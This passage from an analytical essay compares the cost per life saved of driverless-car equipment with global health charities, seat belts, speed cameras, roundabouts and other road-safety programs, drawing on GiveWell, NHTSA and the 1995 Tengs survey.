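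NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes as a Leading Cause of Death* (2020) gives an official count that is nearly the same. The 37,806 people killed in crashes in 2016 lost 1,415,593 years of life, or 37.4 years each. The same data give 12 years for each death from heart disease, 16 for cancer and 38 for accidental poisoning, which is mostly drug overdoses. Crashes were the 13th most common cause of death that year but ranked seventh in years of life lost. Measuring by life-years therefore favors road safety over most medical spending.

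The choice of unit also changes what counts as good value. Freedman and colleagues took their limit of $140,000 per QALY from the Environmental Protection Agency because NHTSA didn't publish one. If every year saved is in full health, that limit equals $2.9 million per road death ($140,000 × 21 years), about a fifth of the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses.

Counting injuries too raises the limit per death avoided from $2.9 million to about $8.5 million. In federal estimates for 2019, the quality of life lost to nonfatal injuries was about 1.9 times the amount lost to deaths. If driverless cars prevent both in the same proportion, they save about 61 QALYs for each death avoided, 21 from the death and 40 from the injuries. Equipment at $10,000 per car then costs about $120,000 per QALY, just under the limit per QALY, and equipment at $20,000 costs about $240,000, well over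 it.

### What global health charities pay

GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities, publishes the most widely used estimates of what it costs charities to save a life. *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage vaccination in northern Nigeria, and $5,500 for malaria nets.

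Newer totals give a similar cost per life. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries in its year ending January 2026, and it expects that money to save 86,000 lives. That is $4,965 per life, and the true cost is lower because the $427 million includes grants whose main purpose wasn't to prevent deaths. The Life You Can Save, which also recommends charities, reports an average of $100 per DALY for its health programs in 2025. If $4,500 gives a child 60 more years of life, the cost is $160 per discounted life-year, so the two organizations' estimates are close.

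A net costs only about $6, but saving a life with nets costs $5,500 because, as GiveWell (2017) explains, most children who get a net would have survived without it. At the current figures, it takes about 900 nets to save one life. Driverless equipment is similar, at about 730 equipped cars per death avoided over the cars' lifetimes. Nearly all of the difference in cost per life comes from the price of each item, $6 for a net and $10,000 for the equipment on one car.

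### The 1995 survey

The classic comparison of American programs, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), collected published cost-effectiveness estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death and adjusted them to common definitions where possible. The cheapest saved more money than they cost, and the most expensive cost over $10 billion per life-year saved. The median was $42,000 per life-year overall, $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

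Prices have more than doubled since then, so the median for injury prevention would be roughly $110,000 per life-year today. The spread between programs is more informative than the medians. According to NCPA, a think tank, the same Harvard research group gathered yearly costs and results for 185 programs. Moving money from the expensive programs to the cheap ones could have doubled the years of life saved.

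Summaries of this work need checking, though. NCPA writes that seat belts on 3% of school buses cost $1.6 million a year, save one child's life a year, and therefore cost $2.8 million per life-year. Those numbers can't all be right, because a schoolchild has about 65 years left, so $1.6 million per child would be about $25,000 per life-year.

### The programs side by side

The American rows below include only deaths, each counted as 21 discounted life-years. The charity rows are based on the assumption that a child who survives lives another 60 years.

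| Program | Cost per death avoided | Cost per discounted life-year | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $130 | GiveWell, 2022–2024 |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | $140 | GiveWell, 2022–2024 |
| Vaccination payments, Nigeria | $4,500 | $160 | GiveWell, 2022–2024 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | $200 | GiveWell, 2022–2024 |
| Federal automatic braking rule | $980,000 | $47,000 | NHTSA's costs and lives saved, 2024 |
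| Median US injury-prevention program | $1.0 million | $48,000 | Tengs and colleagues, 1995 (old prices) |
| Driverless equipment at $10,000 per new car | $7.3 million | $350,000 | Calculated for 2026 |
| Driverless equipment at $20,000 per new car | $14.6 million | $700,000 | Calculated for 2026 |
| Cash for Clunkers, cost to taxpayers | $70 million | $3.3 million | Calculated from program data, 2009 |
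| Replacing every car with a driverless one now | $72 million | $3.4 million | Calculated for 2026 |
| Replacing one old car early | $112 million | $5.3 million | Calculated for 2026 |

By this measure, the braking rule is better value than the median injury program in 1995, while driverless equipment priced at $10,000 is about three times as expensive as that median in today's money.

The 1995 survey used net costs, which subtract savings such as avoided medical bills. Comparing them with the gross cost of driverless cars can make the cars look far less cost-effective than they are. In net terms, driverless equipment at $10,000 would roughly pay for itself, because it would also prevent injuries and damage. At $20,000, the net cost would be about $330,000 per life-year.

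### Other American programs

For most other road-safety and health programs, cost per life depends heavily on where a program operates and whom it reaches. A useful test is how little each would have to achieve to match driverless equipment at $7.3 million per death avoided. The costs in this table are round assumptions:

| Program | Assumed cost | Matches driverless equipment if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed camera | $100,000 a year | it prevents one death every 73 years |
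| Alcohol interlock | $1,000 a year | the driver is 7 times as likely as average to cause a drunk-driving death |
| Roundabout | $2 million, lasting 30 years | it prevents one death every 110 years |
| Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses | $50 per kit | one kit in 146,000 saves a life |
| Help to quit smoking | $1,000 per person who quits for good | one quitter in 2,400 avoids an early death |
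| Vaccination outreach | $1,000 per extra child vaccinated | one child in 15,000 would otherwise have died |

The last two rows adjust for years of life lost. They count 12 years for each smoking death, which is the average for heart disease, and 75 for each child's death.

Naloxone and help with quitting smoking almost certainly pass. Smoking kills far more than one smoker in 2,400, and a naloxone program would fail only if nearly all of its kits went to people who never see an overdose. American vaccination outreach is harder to judge, because the risk to an unvaccinated child depends on how common the diseases are. In northern Nigeria, the charity's figures imply one life saved for every 31 extra infants vaccinated, and saving a life in the United States must take many times more vaccinated infants than that.

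**Seat belts.** At least 9,558 people aged 13 and over died in light vehicles in 2024 while not wearing a seat belt, according to IIHS. If belts halve the risk of death, about 4,800 of them would have survived had they all buckled up, three times as many as putting today's driver assistance on every car would save. Police enforcement that persuaded one in ten to buckle up would save about 480 people a year, and could cost $3.5 billion a year without costing more per life saved than driverless equipment. But people who ignore both the law and the chime in their car will be hard to persuade, and 91% of front-seat occupants already wear belts.

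Speeding was a factor in 29% of US traffic deaths in 2024, or about 11,400. A speed camera doesn't need to prevent many of those deaths to be worth $100,000 a year, as long as the city puts it on a dangerous road. The fines aren't a cost to the country, because they only move money from drivers to the city.

**Alcohol.** *Quick Facts 2024*, from NHTSA, reports 11,904 deaths in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver. If an ignition interlock prevents half of the deaths its user would cause, each death avoided costs $5.2 million for a driver with 10 times the average risk and $2.6 million for one with 20 times. For an average driver, each costs $52 million, so requiring an interlock in every car at that price would be a poor use of money.

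**Road design.** Roundabouts slow traffic and prevent the right-angle collisions that kill people at ordinary intersections. If a $2 million roundabout prevents 90% of deaths, it costs about $1.5 million per death avoided at an intersection that has one death every 20 years. At an intersection that has one every 100 years, it costs $7.4 million per death avoided, about the same as driverless equipment.

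### Whose money is it?

A health department or a donor can move money from one program to another, but a family that decides against a $10,000 self-driving option will probably spend the money on something else for itself. The family can use a comparison with malaria nets to see what a donation could achieve (about two lives saved for $10,000), but the comparison is little help in deciding whether the country should allow or encourage the cars.

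Besides safety, self-driving cars give buyers back time they would have spent driving. If buyers value that time at $10,000 or more, they will buy the equipment for that reason alone, and the lives saved will cost the public nothing.

The comparison is much fairer for subsidies. Their cost per death avoided depends on how many buyers wouldn't have bought the equipment otherwise:

**Public cost per death avoided = subsidy ÷ share of buyers it persuades × cars per death avoided**

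A $3,000 subsidy that persuades 40% of the people who claim it costs taxpayers $3,000 ÷ 0.40 × 728 = $5.5 million per death avoided. If it persuades only 10%, the cost is $22 million. Either way, a government trying to save as many lives as possible anywhere in the world would buy bed nets instead, but a transportation department can't, because its job is to protect people on American roads.

### The cost of the next life

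Published figures are usually averages, and the next life saved often costs more. In an example from GiveWell (2021), $1 million of nets in the areas with the most malaria saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each, and another $2 million in areas with less malaria saves 250, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life. Costs also vary among actual grants. In March 2024, GiveWell estimated $3,500 per life for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

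The cost per death avoided also depends on how far a car is driven. A driverless car driven twice the average distance over its life costs half as much per death avoided, or about $3.7 million, and one driven half the average distance costs $14.6 million. People who drive the most have the best reason to buy first, so the first million cars should cost less per death avoided than the last million.

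### How much money each program can use

Driverless equipment on all 16 million cars sold in a year would cost $160 billion. The charities could save lives at $5,000 each only with a much smaller sum. To spend $160 billion a year at that price, they would have to save 32 million people a year, but only about 4.3 million children under five died in low- and lower-middle-income countries in 2024.

How much less each further dollar achieves depends partly on how much time charities have to grow. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028. He expects the extra money to lower the value of each further dollar, and notes that charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions. But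 he expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund.

The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) says that the charity could use another $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. The charity has an interest in saying so, but malaria still killed about 610,000 people in 2024. The midpoint is $750 million a year, which would buy driverless equipment for 75,000 cars, less than 0.5% of annual car sales. Even if saving a life from malaria cost $8,000, each year's funding would save about 94,000 people, compared with about 100 if it were spent on driverless equipment.

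### Driverless cars as a public health measure

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, writing in The New York Times in December 2025, compared Waymo's safety record to a clinical trial in which the treatment works so well that researchers stop early and offer it to everyone. On this view, crashes are a health problem, and governments should help driverless cars spread.

CDC's *About Transportation Safety* calls crashes a public health concern and puts the cost of crash deaths in 2023 at over $457 billion. The government's health target is 10.1 crash deaths per 100,000 people. The rate rose from 11.2 in 2018 to 12.5 in 2023, according to ODPHP's *Reduce motor vehicle crash-related deaths*.

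The evidence for Waymo is weaker than evidence from a drug trial because nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to human drivers, and the cars haven't yet driven enough miles for researchers to measure their effect on deaths. Replacing the fleet would also take decades, while doctors can give a successful drug to most patients within a few years.

### The case against the lives-saved argument

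Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to companies and officials presenting driverless cars as the only answer to road deaths. They don't dispute that the cars could be safe, but they think this message has crowded out discussion of other remedies. One of their examples is a 2018 prediction by John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, that driverless cars would cut deaths worldwide by 1.25 million a year. That figure covered all road deaths in the world, including those in countries where many roads have no lane markings for the cars to follow.

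Their alternative is the Safe System approach, which began in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia. Under this approach, road designers expect drivers to make mistakes and are responsible for keeping those mistakes from being fatal, using lower speeds, roundabouts, and barriers between opposing lanes. Bailey and Erickson cite an analysis of 53 countries where the countries using this approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines.

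Speed bumps in poorer countries cost about $5 for each healthy year of life gained, according to *Saving millions for just a few dollars*, an older article by Brown.

Some of their American evidence is less convincing. They report that deaths in Minnesota, an early adopter, fell by 40% in ten years, but national deaths also fell by 23% between 2003 and 2013. They also cite a Maryland study in which roundabouts eliminated fatal crashes. Fatal crashes are so rare at any one intersection that a few converted intersections could easily have none for several years by chance.

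Europe's lower death rate is better evidence that the United States could prevent many more road deaths without driverless cars. In 2019 the European Union had 5.1 road deaths per 100,000 people and the United States had 11.0, according to ITF, an intergovernmental transport organization. At the European rate, about 22,000 fewer people would have died on American roads in 2024, twice the 11,000 a year that driverless cars would save if they drove half of all miles. Part of the gap exists because Americans drive more, which better roads wouldn't change.

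### How each side answers the other

Supporters of driverless cars can reply that Americans have known about these remedies for decades and haven't used them enough. Traffic deaths rose from 32,479 in 2011 to 39,254 in 2024. Bailey and Erickson suggested that the first part of that rise might be normal variation. That looks doubtful now, because deaths have been above the 2011 level every year since. Speed cameras and lower limits also need political support in thousands of places, while a driverless car needs only a willing buyer and a state that allows it.

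In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, argued that waiting would mean more deaths and that the country couldn't stand idly by until self-driving cars were perfect. Bailey and Erickson replied that nobody was standing idly by, because engineers and officials were already working on other solutions. Annual road deaths fell by about 6,600 between 2021 and 2025, which gives their reply some support, because driverless cars drove too few miles to have contributed much.

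Their claim that the argument draws attention away from cheaper remedies is harder to confirm. They show that carmakers, consultants and officials repeat the argument, but not that any government cut spending on safer roads because of it. Buyers and investors pay for driverless cars, while governments pay for roundabouts, so the two compete much more for attention than for money.

Better roads and enforcement would prevent some of the same deaths as driverless cars. If they cut deaths by a third first, driverless equipment at $10,000 would cost $11 million per death avoided instead of $7.3 million. The cheaper measures can also start sooner. Persuading one in ten unbelted people to buckle up from 2027 would avoid about 4,300 deaths by the end of 2035. Robotaxis that doubled their share of driving every year would avoid about 1,300 in that time.
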